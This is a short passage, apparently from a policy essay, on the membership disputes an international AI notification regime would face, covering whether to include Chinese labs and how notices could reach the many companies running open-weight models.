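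Membership would also cause disputes. Without Chinese labs, the regime would miss whatever their models do, but including them would make American officials less willing to share anything. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could search their own tests but not their users' computers. For those models, the notices would have to reach the companies that run them, which may number in the thousands.
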